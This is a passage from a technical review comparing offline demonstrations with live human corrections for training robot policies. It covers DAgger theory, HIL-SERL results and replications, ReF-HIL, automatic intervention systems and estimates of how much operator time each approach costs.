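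The proof compares the teacher and the cloned policy when both start from the same state and face the same random outcomes. They produce the same attempt until they first disagree, so the probability p that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. Demonstrations therefore measure how often the policy will depart from what the teacher would do when it acts alone, even though the teacher controlled the recorded attempts, and Δ is at most Rp.

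The older argument replaced p with Tε, which can be far too pessimistic. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, Tε is 100%, but p is 63% if the mistakes are independent and only 1% if they all fall in one episode out of every hundred.

Foster and colleagues also describe a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1, where every method, live or offline, has an excess cost of at least order T/n. So under their assumptions, no live method can beat cloning on every set of tasks and policies. DAgger keeps an advantage when each time step has its own policy, because u then replaces R in the bound. This is why the theorem is compatible with the large separation in the table.

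In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't significantly increase the loss from cloning. The learner had the same network architecture as the program it copied, so it could represent that program's policy. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences needed a more complicated policy, and the loss grew.

### A learner that cannot copy its teacher

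A robot's network probably can't represent a person's policy exactly, and in that case live teaching has a different advantage. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the teacher's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second move can repair a bad first one. An offline learner has to copy the complicated pattern, while a learner using DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the repair. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived.

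Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turned this idea into a more general result. A person who can pass an obstacle on either side may choose a side for reasons the robot can't observe. Predicting the choice is hard, but knowing that both sides are equally good may be easy. Their method, OVI, therefore needs a set of candidate value functions that includes the teacher's Q(s, a), and doesn't need to represent the teacher's policy. It learns one time step after another:

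1. Run the policy learned so far, and ask the teacher for an action in each state it reaches at the current time step.
2. Find the candidate value function that rates the teacher's actions furthest above the policy's.
3. Shift the policy towards actions that this function rates highly, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

If the teacher's lead over the policy is small under the least favourable candidate value function, it is also small under the true one, so the policy performs nearly as well as the teacher.

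Recorded demonstrations can't support this approach in general, because a policy that aims for the teacher's return without copying its actions can reach states the teacher never visited, and the recordings contain nothing about those states. Viano and colleagues describe two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions in which every offline learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states.

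Knowing the exact reward function is also not enough, even with a live teacher. The learner then knows which states are good but not which actions lead to them, so in the worst case it again needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of states.

They also tested OVI on four simulated control tasks. The teacher was a trained network with 64 units per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. The offline methods received ten demonstrations and the live methods ten rounds of labels. With 64 units, cloning and DAgger did well on every task, but both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI performed well even with 2 units. DAgger and OVI both had live labels, so the gap between them is due to the learning rule. An offline method based on value functions also generally deteriorated faster than OVI, which suggests that small learners benefit from having live labels and value estimates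 together. However, the number of labels for which OVI is proven to work is enormous, since it grows with the fifth power of T.

### Paying for each label

A teacher may have to label a hundred states in each episode, which a count of episodes doesn't show. Li and Zhang instead count every labelled state, giving a recorded state and action a weight of 1 and a live label a weight of C, which is at least 1.

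Their live method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the attempt, asks the teacher about it and updates before asking again. Labelling whole episodes is less efficient because the later labels can't benefit from what the learner would have gained from the earlier ones. Under the assumptions of a deterministic teacher that the learner can represent, STAGGER has the better guarantee for the same cost when

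$$C \ll \frac{R}{u}$$

If each of 100 steps can earn a reward of 1 and a mistake lowers the total reward by at most 2, then R/u is 50, and a live label could be worth buying even at many times the price of a recorded one. If only success earns a reward of 1 and a single mistake can ruin the attempt, R/u is 1 and the guarantee gives no reason to pay for live labels. But a success reward doesn't favour demonstrations if a mistake lowers the chance of success by at most 2 percentage points, because u is then 0.02 and R/u is 50.

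On four simulated movement tasks, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning to reach a given level of performance, and on several it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. Its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. The teacher was again a trained network rather than a person, so fatigue and changes of mind didn't affect the labels.

Li and Zhang also studied a learner that starts with demonstrations and then queries the expert. Their algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, discards every policy that disagrees with the demonstrations, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly as good as the better of those for behavior cloning and STAGGER, and sometimes the combination does much better than either. For example, suppose an agent drives along a cliff edge with a safe slope beside it. A wrong move on the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a rest area with a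 way out that no demonstration shows.

Cloning has to learn nearly the whole slope to avoid getting stuck in the rest area. A live learner without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much. Demonstrations that cover the edge keep the combined learner from falling before it reaches the rest area, where it needs very few live labels. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, the combined learner clearly beat both pure methods at the same total cost when it started with 800 recorded actions. Starting with only 200 recorded actions left too much of the edge uncovered.

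On the movement tasks, a suitable mixture also did best when live labels cost twice as much as recorded ones. When both cost the same, it did about as well as STAGGER.

### When the agent also receives a reward

All these results compare the learner with its teacher, and imitation gives it no reliable way to do better. A reward lets the agent find out for itself which unfamiliar actions work. Hybrid reinforcement learning combines such practice with a fixed set of earlier data. In *Hybrid RL* (2022), the algorithm Hy-Q takes the action with the highest estimated value, adds the result to the prior data, and refits its estimates f to all of it:

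$$f(s,a) \approx r + \max_{a'} f(s',a')$$

RLPD, like Hy-Q, mixes prior data with new experience. If the prior data lacks a bad action, the learner may overestimate that action's value. A purely offline learner can't discover the error, but Hy-Q will try the action, get a poor result and lower its estimate. The prior data can therefore omit most ways of failing.

The prior data should include the states and actions of some good policy, a condition called partial coverage. If recordings of the memory-card task all stop just above the slot, the robot still has to discover the final push by chance. According to Li and Zhang, *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) is one of the papers proving that hybrid learning saves data under partial coverage. They also say *Hybrid RL* proves that, under some structural assumptions about the environment, prior data can remove computational barriers that arise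 when learning from practice alone.

In this kind of learning, the agent's own practice provides information about the states its policy reaches, which is part of what the teacher provides in DAgger. The human input can stay offline, although someone has to supply a reward.

*RLIF* gets its reward from when people take over during training. DAgger assumes that the teacher is close to optimal, so it can go wrong when corrections are clumsy. Suppose an operator always notices a tilted card but takes 30 awkward steps to straighten it. A policy that imitates the operator learns those 30 steps. If RLIF gives a reward of −1 just before each takeover and uses a discount factor of 0.97, a takeover at step 10 gives a return of −0.74, a takeover at step 50 gives −0.22, and an attempt without one gives 0. The agent gets the highest return by never tilting the card, which the operator didn't have to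 demonstrate.

RLIF needs the operator's corrections to be well timed rather than good. If the operator takes over during a harmless movement, the agent learns to avoid that movement. If nobody objects to an idle arm, staying still also gives a return of 0. RLIF and DAgger both use live human input, so any advantage RLIF has over DAgger comes from what it learns from the interventions.

### What real teachers do differently

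The theorems predict that live teaching should save the most data on long tasks where individual mistakes are easy to correct, and with learners too simple to copy the teacher. It should save little if a single mistake makes the attempt fail, or if a large network with shared weights copies a consistent teacher. Human teachers violate several of the assumptions behind these predictions.

People rarely act deterministically, and a dataset from six operators is almost never deterministic. For random teachers, Foster and colleagues' bound on the performance gap between learner and teacher shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In general, live methods can't avoid this slower rate either. But the slow part of the bound depends only on variation that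 affects the result, so an operator who passes an obstacle on a random side adds nothing to it if both sides work equally well.

Teachers also know things the robot can't see, such as how heavy a box is, which the robot's policy has to infer from what has happened so far. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning* (2022) analyses tasks with this kind of hidden context. If the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable, a live-taught policy that remembers the history can match the teacher's average performance in the long run, whereas a policy trained only on demonstrations has difficulty doing so. This is a reason to expect more from live teaching than Foster and colleagues' theorem suggests.

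DAgger's guarantee assumes a label for every state the learner visits, so it doesn't directly apply to HG-DAgger, which records only interventions. If a policy learns to start recovering only after a delay of roughly 15 robot actions, as in *Robot Learning on the Job*, a mistake that should take 2 steps to correct could take about 17.

The theorems also simplify how effort is measured. Li and Zhang don't count the robot's practice, and they note that giving one short burst of corrections may take less effort than labelling each state in that burst separately.

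## Which makes agents learn faster?

The theorems assume a teacher who can name a good action in any state the learner reaches, but people are less reliable. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) asked 16 students from an introductory computer science course to teach two simple simulated tasks, once by demonstration and once by evaluative feedback. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 300 steps. In Mountain Car, it drives an underpowered car up a hill in as few steps as possible.

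A student demonstrated by driving with the keyboard, and the agent learned to copy the driving. The student gave feedback by watching the agent drive and pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it, and the agent learned from this feedback using TAMER. Both learners looked up the most similar recorded cases, and neither received the task's own reward. The comparison therefore used similar learners but changed both the timing of the help and the kind of signal.

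Demonstrations produced better policies than feedback on both tasks, but the gap depended on which method students used first. Each student taught with both methods, and when Knox and colleagues compared only the second method each student used, demonstrations and feedback did almost equally well. Students who gave feedback second had already driven the cart or car themselves, and Knox and colleagues suspect that people need to know a task before they can give an agent good feedback.

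The evidence for this is thin. A simulated coin toss set the order, and only two of the 16 students gave feedback second on Cart Pole. On Mountain Car, where three students didn't finish, only four gave feedback second. The gap on Cart Pole also narrowed partly because demonstrations got worse when they came second. After 11 students, the researchers began telling people to give feedback more often. Scores for feedback then rose, but so did scores for demonstration, which the advice didn't cover.

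Knox and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance because they had so few students. The two methods also produced different amounts of data from the same number of episodes. A student who balances the pole for 200 steps records 200 actions, while an agent that drops it after 20 steps gives its trainer only 20 actions to judge.

### Labelling mistakes from a video

A fairer test of timing would ask people for actions in both conditions. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, did this with ten students familiar with robotics. The robot arm had to push one block clear of a cluster.

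In one condition, the arm learned from 60 demonstrations that the student gave with a game controller. In the other, a version of DAgger, it learned from 20 demonstrations and then made 40 attempts of its own, in two rounds. The student watched a half-speed video of each attempt and used a mouse to mark what the arm should have done.

The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, against about 40% for those trained with corrections. Laskey and colleagues found evidence for two explanations of the gap. When five of the students drove the arm and then tried to reproduce their own commands with the mouse, the two sets correlated at only 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension, so the labels didn't match how the students would have acted. The half-trained policies also moved the arm into positions where it had to reverse or turn sharply, which made the right actions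 harder to learn.

With a perfect simulated teacher, whether corrections beat demonstrations depended on the learner, as the theory predicts. On 100 random grid worlds, corrections did better when the learner was a linear classifier, which was too simple to copy the teacher. When the learner was a deep decision tree, both methods reached the teacher's performance at the same rate. Replacing 30% of the labels with random ones slowed both methods by a similar amount.

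The students had to imagine the effect of a correction they never saw carried out, and they used a different device from the one they demonstrated with, so the robot's 20-point loss doesn't show that help during training is worse. HG-DAgger removes both problems by letting the person take control.

### HIL-SERL's results

HIL-SERL, the system that trained the memory-card robot, adds reinforcement learning to this kind of takeover. Luo and colleagues released it in October 2024 and published it in *Science Robotics* in 2025. Most tasks use the memory-card robot's routine of 20 to 30 demonstrations, a trained success classifier, and an operator who takes over during practice. The operator's actions go into both the demonstration and practice buffers, while the policy's go only into the practice buffer. The operator intervenes often at first, then less as the policy improves.

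Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the critics overestimate values and can destabilise training. For example, if an operator always rescues a badly tilted card, the critics may learn to assign high value to states where the card is badly tilted.

The table gives the results for the 12 separately trained tasks. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on every task. The imitation baseline was HG-DAgger, except on the last two tasks, where it was behaviour cloning from 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively.

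| Task | Training time | Robot steps | Imitation success | Seconds per success, imitation and HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 32,000 | 29% | 8.3 and 4.8 |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 h | 21,000 | 79% | 6.7 and 3.3 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 50,000 | 26% | 13.4 and 6.7 |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 28,000 | 95% | 7.2 and 4.2 |
| Fit a shelf's first side panel | 2 h | 31,000 | 77% | 6.5 and 2.7 |
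| Fit its second side panel | 1.75 h | 36,000 | 79% | 5.0 and 2.4 |
| Fit its top panel | 1 h | 18,000 | 35% | 8.9 and 2.4 |
| Mount part of a car dashboard | 2 h | 36,000 | 41% | 20.3 and 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 43,000 | 79% | 16.1 and 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 108,000 | 2% | 9.1 and 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 10,000 | 8% | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 25,000 | 46% | 3.9 and 3.8 |

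The imitation baselines averaged 49.7% overall and 54% on the ten tasks with HG-DAgger. Luo and colleagues matched HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL in the same way as for the memory card, so the learning rule is again the likely cause of the gap. In practice, HG-DAgger needed more frequent human help, so extra human work doesn't explain HIL-SERL's lead.

HG-DAgger's success rate also fluctuated during training rather than rising steadily, so it isn't clear that more hours of training would have closed the gap.

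### Corrections worked best with practice

Luo and colleagues ran additional versions of the system on three tasks. The results for two of these tasks, the memory card and the dashboard, form a two-by-two table.

| | 200 demonstrations, no live corrections | About 20 demonstrations plus live corrections |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | Card 12%, dashboard 35% | Card 29%, dashboard 41% |
| **Reinforcement learning** | Card 48%, dashboard 0% | Card 100%, dashboard 100% |

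Live corrections helped far more when the robot could also practise for a reward. Moving from demonstrations to corrections added 17 points on the card task and 6 on the dashboard with imitation, but 52 and 100 with reinforcement learning.

Practice depended just as much on corrections. On the dashboard task, the reinforcement learner with 200 demonstrations did worse than a policy that only copied them. Two arms had to grasp the part, lift it and line up several pins before the classifier gave any reward, and the learner probably never got that far by itself. An operator could move the arms into position for the learner to try the last step.

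The table's columns also differ in which states the human data cover and in how much work people did, so neither the full 52 points nor the full 100 can be credited to giving the help during training. Comparisons within a column are cleaner because the learning rule changes while the human data stay similar.

The learning rule mattered greatly even among methods that started from the same 200 demonstrations. On the card task, residual reinforcement learning scored 0% and DAPG 8%, while IBRL, which mixes a cloned policy with one learned from practice, scored 75%. A study that tried only one of these methods could have concluded that demonstrations were nearly useless or quite effective, depending on the method. However, the HIL-SERL team ran all three, and specialists in one of them might have got better results with it.

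Maps of where the arm went during training suggest why corrections and practice worked well together. With HIL-SERL, the arm's paths to the memory-card slot gradually formed a funnel, wide at the starting positions and narrow at the slot. The robot had practised on both sides of the operator's paths and learned to return to them. HG-DAgger's paths stayed more spread out. It could copy a correction, but without a reward it could not learn which of its own small variations on that correction worked.

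### Tasks where live corrections weren't needed

Flipping an object in a pan is the main exception among the three tasks. Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations and no interventions reached 100% success, the same as the full system. Cloning reached 47% with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200, so more demonstrations didn't help until the robot could practise. Residual reinforcement learning, which failed completely on the other two tasks, reached 97%.

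One explanation is that the flip is a short, fast movement that a robot can refine by repeating it. A base policy that succeeds about half the time earns frequent rewards, and an operator can do little once the pan is moving. When inserting a memory card, however, the robot must keep reacting to small errors in contact, and a wrong approach can use up the whole attempt.

In the Jenga task, the robot cracks a whip to knock one block out of a tower. An attempt lasts two seconds, about as long as the operators in *Robot Learning on the Job* took to react to a mistake. Luo and colleagues therefore gave the robot 30 demonstrations and no live corrections.

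A person still helped during training by labelling each attempt a success or a failure, in place of the usual classifier. At 20 steps per attempt, 10,000 steps come to 500 labels. The Jenga result shows that a robot can learn without corrections, but it isn't an example of learning from offline human priors alone.

### Do other teams get the same results?

HIL-SERL has become a standard baseline, but other teams testing it on their own robots have rarely matched its perfect scores. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports that it averaged 81% over five tasks, with people controlling 34.3% of the steps. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports an average of 58% over five tasks, with people controlling 47.1% of the steps, and only 10% on an assembly task after 140 minutes.

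*Res-HIL* contains the most useful of these tests for comparing demonstrations with live teaching, because it reports how long people spent recording demonstrations. The cloned policy used ACT, a network that predicts short sequences of actions, and learned from 100 demonstrations. HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations and trained for 20 minutes on the easiest task and 45 on the others. The table is based on the assumptions that 20 demonstrations took a fifth as long as 100 and that the operator watched the whole training session.

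| Task | Cloning, human time | Cloning, success | HIL-SERL, human time | HIL-SERL, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg, small variations in angle | 30 min | 84% | 26 min | 100% |
| Insert a peg, large variations in angle | 30 min | 60% | 51 min | 94% |
| Fit a vent lid | 45 min | 80% | 54 min | 84% |
| Route and plug in a cable, two cameras | 60 min | 80% | 57 min | 0% |
| Route and plug in a cable, three cameras | 60 min | 92% | 57 min | 0% |

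For similar amounts of human time, HIL-SERL did better on the easier peg task and cloning did much better on both cable tasks. On the harder peg task, HIL-SERL had about 20 more minutes of human time. Each online result is an average over three training runs whose scores differed by at most 4 points, so luck in a single run doesn't explain the pattern. However, the two methods differ in their networks and learning rules as well as in the timing of human input.

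The length of the task probably matters most. In the cable tasks, the robot must pass the cable around an obstacle and then plug it in. HIL-SERL gets its reward only after both steps, but cloning receives a target for every step, so it can learn the first half without completing the second.

Training curves also show that the faster method depends on the success rate required. After ten minutes of practice, HIL-SERL succeeded 30% of the time on the harder peg task, half the rate of the policy cloned from 100 demonstrations. By the end of training, it scored 34 points higher than that policy. Recording demonstrations would have been the faster way to get a robot that worked some of the time, but a success rate above 90% would have required letting the robot practise.

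*Res-HIL* introduces a method that keeps the early benefit of cloning but can improve beyond the cloned policy. The method freezes a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and learns a correction from practice and live interventions. After ten minutes, it had reached 92% success on the three-camera cable task, while HIL-SERL was still at 0%, and it finished at 100%. Both methods had 20 demonstrations and the same rule for when to intervene, so the difference comes mainly from how they used the human data. Without the term that trains the correction to match the human actions, success on the easier peg task fell from 100% to 20%.

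### HIL-SERL's low scores in ReF-HIL

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL, reports far lower scores for HIL-SERL. All the methods in its table started with the same 20 demonstrations and received live corrections.

| Method | Push a T-shaped block | Unscrew a cap | Fit a gear | Insert a plug | Route a two-branch cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
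| HG-DAgger | 86.7% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| HIL-SERL | 16.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| SILRI | 55.0% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| ReF-HIL | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% |

HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, the reverse of the original result. The team had developed neither method, so it had no obvious reason to favour either. The timing and kind of human signal were the same, so the remaining explanations are the learning rule and the set-up.

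One difference between the experiments is training time. ReF-HIL's method reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its experiments were designed around learning in about that time. The original HIL-SERL runs mostly took 1 to 2.5 hours, though that includes pauses and task resets. If HIL-SERL starts slowly and finishes well, as it did on the harder peg task in *Res-HIL*, a short run will make it look worse than imitation.

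The policy's inputs also differed. In the original card experiments, they included the arm's position relative to where it had started. *ReF-HIL* lists speed, forces, gripper opening and the direction of gravity among the inputs, but not position. This change may have hurt HIL-SERL more than HG-DAgger, although nobody has tested this. The team also adapted HIL-SERL's public code to its own arm, and a reinforcement learner's many settings often need adjusting for a new robot.

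The tasks also differed in length. In the original experiments, the robot began the memory card, solid-state drive and shelf panel tasks with the part already in its gripper. In ReF-HIL's plug and cable tasks, the robot must first pick up the object, and the cable task then repeats the process for a second branch. But length can't be the whole explanation, because HIL-SERL also did badly at pushing a block and unscrewing a cap.

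Reported results can also differ because teams count successes differently. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which introduced SILRI, counts an attempt as a success only if the robot completes it without help, and notes that earlier work also counted attempts in which a person intervened. This affects the reported success rates during training. It is less likely to explain the gap in final scores, because the HIL-SERL and ReF-HIL teams both measured those in separate tests after training.

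Each of ReF-HIL's scores comes from three batches of 20 attempts by one trained policy, so the small spread between batches doesn't show how much the scores would change if the team trained the robot again. Still, the 70-point difference on the block task is too large to be luck in the test attempts.

### Why reinforcement learning can start slowly

The ReF-HIL method was designed for the slow early stage of training. A critic that has seen few successes gives low values to steps far from the goal, even when a person took exactly the right action there. ReF-HIL trains a second set of critics on successful human recordings, including live takeovers that end in success, and on attempts that people marked as beyond rescue. These critics supply a minimum value for a reference action, which is the action that a policy trained on the successful recordings would take. In simplified form, the penalty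 is

$$L_{\text{floor}} = \left[\max\left(0,\; I(s)-B(s)\right)\right]^2$$

I(s) is the second set's estimate for the reference action, and B(s) is the main critic's. If I(s) is 0.6 and B(s) is 0.2, the penalty is 0.16 and training raises B(s). If B(s) is 0.8, there is no penalty, because practice may have shown that the robot can do better than the recordings.

When a person intervenes, the method also lowers the values of up to ten actions taken just before the takeover, relative to the reference action. A "fence" then limits the policy to actions reasonably close to what people have done in similar states. Within these limits, the policy can choose the action with the highest critic value, with no penalty for differing from the person.

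After five minutes of training, the critic's estimates for a successful cable-routing attempt were nearly five times closer to the true returns with the minimum value than without it. Removing the minimum lowered the final success rate on that task from 95% to 46.7%. Adding an imitation penalty *inside* the fence also slowed learning. After about 70 minutes, that version had reached a 45% success rate, against 90% for the normal one, though each was trained only once.

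Human data therefore seem to speed up learning most when they help the critic early without tying the policy to the person's exact actions later. HG-DAgger gets the early help, but its policy keeps imitating what people did. A policy trained with HIL-SERL can improve on human actions, though it may spend much of a short session learning which states are worth reaching.

### Can a program give the corrections?

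*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether a person has to give the corrections. Its system, AutoSERL, replaces the operator's interventions with automatic ones. Given the same training time, AutoSERL had higher success rates than SERL, which started with 20 demonstrations and had no interventions. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL also reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL with a human operator.

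Nobody gives AutoSERL's policy feedback during training, so its human input is an offline prior. Its results suggest that much of the speed people credit to live teaching comes from returning the robot to useful states, which a program can sometimes do just as well. But HIL-SERL could already learn to do the tasks tested perfectly. An automatic system may be less able to choose a good correction when a robot drops a part or tangles a cable in a way the system's designers didn't expect.

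## How much human time does each take?

With AutoSERL, an operator doesn't have to correct the robot during training, but someone first has to record a demonstration and define the regions where the robot tends to fail. Many methods that save human time during training add work before it, so a fair comparison has to count both. It also has to cover more than one training run, because teams retrain policies when they change a network or fix a bug.

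| Cost | What people do | What carries over to the next policy |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Record the task, often by remote control | The recordings, if the robot and task stay the same |
| Reward | Write and debug a scoring rule, or label images for a success classifier | The finished reward, until a policy finds a fault in it |
| Supervision | Watch the robot practise and take over when it goes wrong | The recorded corrections, but not the hours of watching |
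| Labels | Score attempts or compare clips | The labels and the reward model, if new policies behave in similar ways |
| Resets | Put the objects back after each attempt | Nothing, unless the team builds a way to automate resets |

If a team spends F hours once and V hours on each policy, training n policies takes F + nV hours of human time. Demonstrations mostly add to F, and live supervision mostly adds to V.

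### A worked example

Suppose a team wants a robot arm to learn a task that takes ten seconds. It could record 200 demonstrations and clone them, or it could train the robot for two hours with live corrections, as in HIL-SERL. The example assumes the following:

- A person takes ten seconds to put the objects back after each attempt, so the robot moves for half of the session. (The memory-card robot moved for 53 of its 90 minutes.)
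- Live training starts with 20 demonstrations and a success classifier that takes five minutes to prepare.
- The operator steers for 60% of the robot's motion in the first half-hour, then 40%, 20% and 10% in the next three.
- The operator stays for the whole session.

The table gives the operator's time in minutes, rounded to the nearest minute.

| | 200 demonstrations | Two hours of live training |
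|---|---|---|
| Recording demonstrations | 33 | 3 |
| Steering during practice | 0 | 20 |
| Watching | 0 | 41 |
| Resetting | 33 | 63 |
| Preparing the classifier | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 67 | 132 |

The operator spends 33 minutes at the controls to record the demonstrations and 23 minutes in live training. But counting all the work, live training takes longer, at 132 minutes compared with 67 for the demonstrations.

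If the team trains five policies, the demonstrations still take 67 minutes, while live training takes about 612 (12 minutes of preparation and five sessions of 120). The figure for live training is probably too high, because later runs could start with the corrections from earlier ones and might need less supervision. The demonstrations may also be quick to collect but inadequate. On the memory-card task, cloning 200 demonstrations gave a success rate of 12%, against 100% for HIL-SERL. If the cloned policy were then trained further by reinforcement learning, someone would have to reset the objects for that too.

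### Fewer interventions

Several systems from 2026 try to reduce the operator's work. Their headline percentages are hard to compare because some are relative changes and others are differences in percentage points. For example, a drop in interventions from 50% of steps to 40% is a reduction of 10 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 20%.

In *E2HiL*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more from the same corrections. Their method estimates how much each stored action would change the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. It then skips the 10% of actions with the largest effect and the 5% with the smallest when updating the policy. Actions with a very large effect can make the policy settle too early on one way of doing the task, while those with a tiny effect teach it almost nothing. Most of the skipped actions came from human interventions, so the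 policy did not learn directly from part of the operator's work, although the critics still did. On a block-insertion task, skipping the same share of actions at random helped much less.

Deng and colleagues claim 24.9% higher success and 9.3% fewer interventions over ten tasks. They don't explain how they combined their experiments, but averaging their three comparisons, weighted by the number of tasks in each, gives results within a tenth of a point of both figures. If they used that average, the 24.9% mixes a relative gain of 45% on four tasks with percentage-point gains on the others. The table below instead uses their six-task comparison with HIL-SERL because it gives the underlying rates.

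UniIntervene replaces most of the operator's corrections with a learned model. The model estimates how close the robot is to success and takes over when that estimate hasn't risen for several steps. It then looks up a promising state that followed a similar problem in an earlier attempt and steers the robot towards it. A person still deals with the problems the model can't solve.

UniIntervene++ learns during training whether to give control to the policy, to a routine that guides the arm back to a recorded demonstration, or to CodePolicy, a program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The system also withholds help at regular intervals to test what the policy can do alone.

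| System | Tasks | Compared with | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2HiL | 6 | HIL-SERL | 66.7% to 84.2% (17.5 points, 26% relative) | 59.4% to 50.0% (9.4 points, 16% relative) |
| UniIntervene | 5 | HIL-SERL | 81% to 88% (7 points, 8.6% relative) | 34.3% to 14.6% (19.7 points, 57% relative) |
| UniIntervene++ | 5 | Best baseline on each measure | 83.7% to 89.7% (6 points, 7% relative) | 14.3% to 0.8% (13.5 points, 94.6% relative) |

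The headline figures for UniIntervene, 8.6% and 57%, are both relative. Its gain in success is seven more successful attempts out of 100. For UniIntervene++, HIL-SERL and UniIntervene tied as the best baseline on success, and AutoSERL was the best on human control. Every method in the table allowed people to intervene during training, so the savings come from the learning rule or from automation, not from the timing of human help.

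The saving also depends on how often people intervened in the baseline. The same laboratory tested HIL-SERL for both UniIntervene papers, with the same model of arm. On a whiteboard-wiping task, people controlled 30.5% of HIL-SERL's steps in *UniIntervene* and 63.1% in *UniIntervene++*. UniIntervene's rate on that task was 10.9% in both papers, so its saving relative to HIL-SERL was 64% in the first and 83% in the second. The operator decides when to take over, so a more cautious operator could raise the baseline's rate.

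Some of the work saved during training is also done beforehand instead. UniIntervene needs successful and failed attempts at each task to train its estimate of progress and build its library of recoveries. For each of the five tasks, the team selected 120 to 240 recovery targets from about 3,600 to 41,000 candidate segments.

UniIntervene++ doesn't need this earlier training stage, but it relies heavily on the CodePolicy program. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the team removed it. Someone has to adapt CodePolicy to each task, and *UniIntervene++* doesn't report how long this takes. Assistance still controlled 56% of the robot's steps, and nearly all of it was automatic. So an engineer may have done some of the work in advance that an operator would otherwise have done live.

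CodePolicy was useful partly because it could recover from mistakes that a demonstration didn't show. When the gripper closed without catching a ring, AutoSERL guided the arm back to the demonstrated path but didn't reopen the gripper, so the robot carried on without the ring. CodePolicy opened the gripper and tried again.

### The time spent watching

The operator may have to stay even when the intervention rate is 0.8%. With UniIntervene++, people mostly took over early in training, when the policy could still do something unsafe, so someone had to watch for that. In the worked example, cutting interventions by 57% would mean the operator spent about 11 minutes watching instead of steering, and the total would stay at 132 minutes. If the operator could leave after the first half-hour and the robot could reset itself, the total would fall to 42 minutes.

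Watching a robot may still be easier than steering it. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people reported an average workload of 18.3 when they supervised a robot arm using their gaze and 32.5 when they drove it with a joystick. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people rated their workload at 32.9 when a drilling robot worked semi-autonomously and 61.7 when they controlled it remotely.

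The reduction was smaller in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), where people directed a group of robots. A helper robot took over the detailed steering, and workload fell from 11.9 to 9.7 on a 21-point scale. People still had to follow the group's shape and choose when to give the next command.

None of these robots was learning. A learning robot could be more tiring to watch, because its mistakes change as it improves and the operator can't rely on its earlier behavior. Workload scores also don't convert into minutes. But even if a minute of watching counted as half a minute of work, live training in the example would take 111 minutes of work, well above the 67 for demonstrations.

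### Recorded failures that save labels

A person who compares clips can waste many answers on teaching a reward model that random flailing is bad. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used recorded data to teach it this beforehand. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), works as follows:

1. Record poor behaviour, such as 50,000 random actions, and give every action the lowest reward the task allows, for example zero.
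2. Train the reward model to predict these low rewards.
3. Put the same data in the agent's replay buffer and let the agent practise briefly, so that its behaviour changes.
4. Start asking a person to compare clips, including the new behaviour.

Some of the zeros are wrong because random actions occasionally help, but the error is small if the recorded behaviour is poor. The data can also come from another task. In three simulated experiments, recordings of a partly trained agent doing a related task worked about as well as recordings of random actions on the target task.

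Programs gave the preferences in most of the tests. Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-learning methods on nine simulated robot tasks, for 36 comparisons. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of them and made no significant difference in the other 13. The original methods received the same poor data and the same number of preferences, so the gain comes from how SDP used the data.

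Sixteen people then taught agents two simpler simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. With 40 preferences on the pendulum task and 48 on the cart task, SDP again did significantly better than PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures. This shows that an agent can learn more from each preference, but not how many fewer preferences a person could give and still get the same performance.

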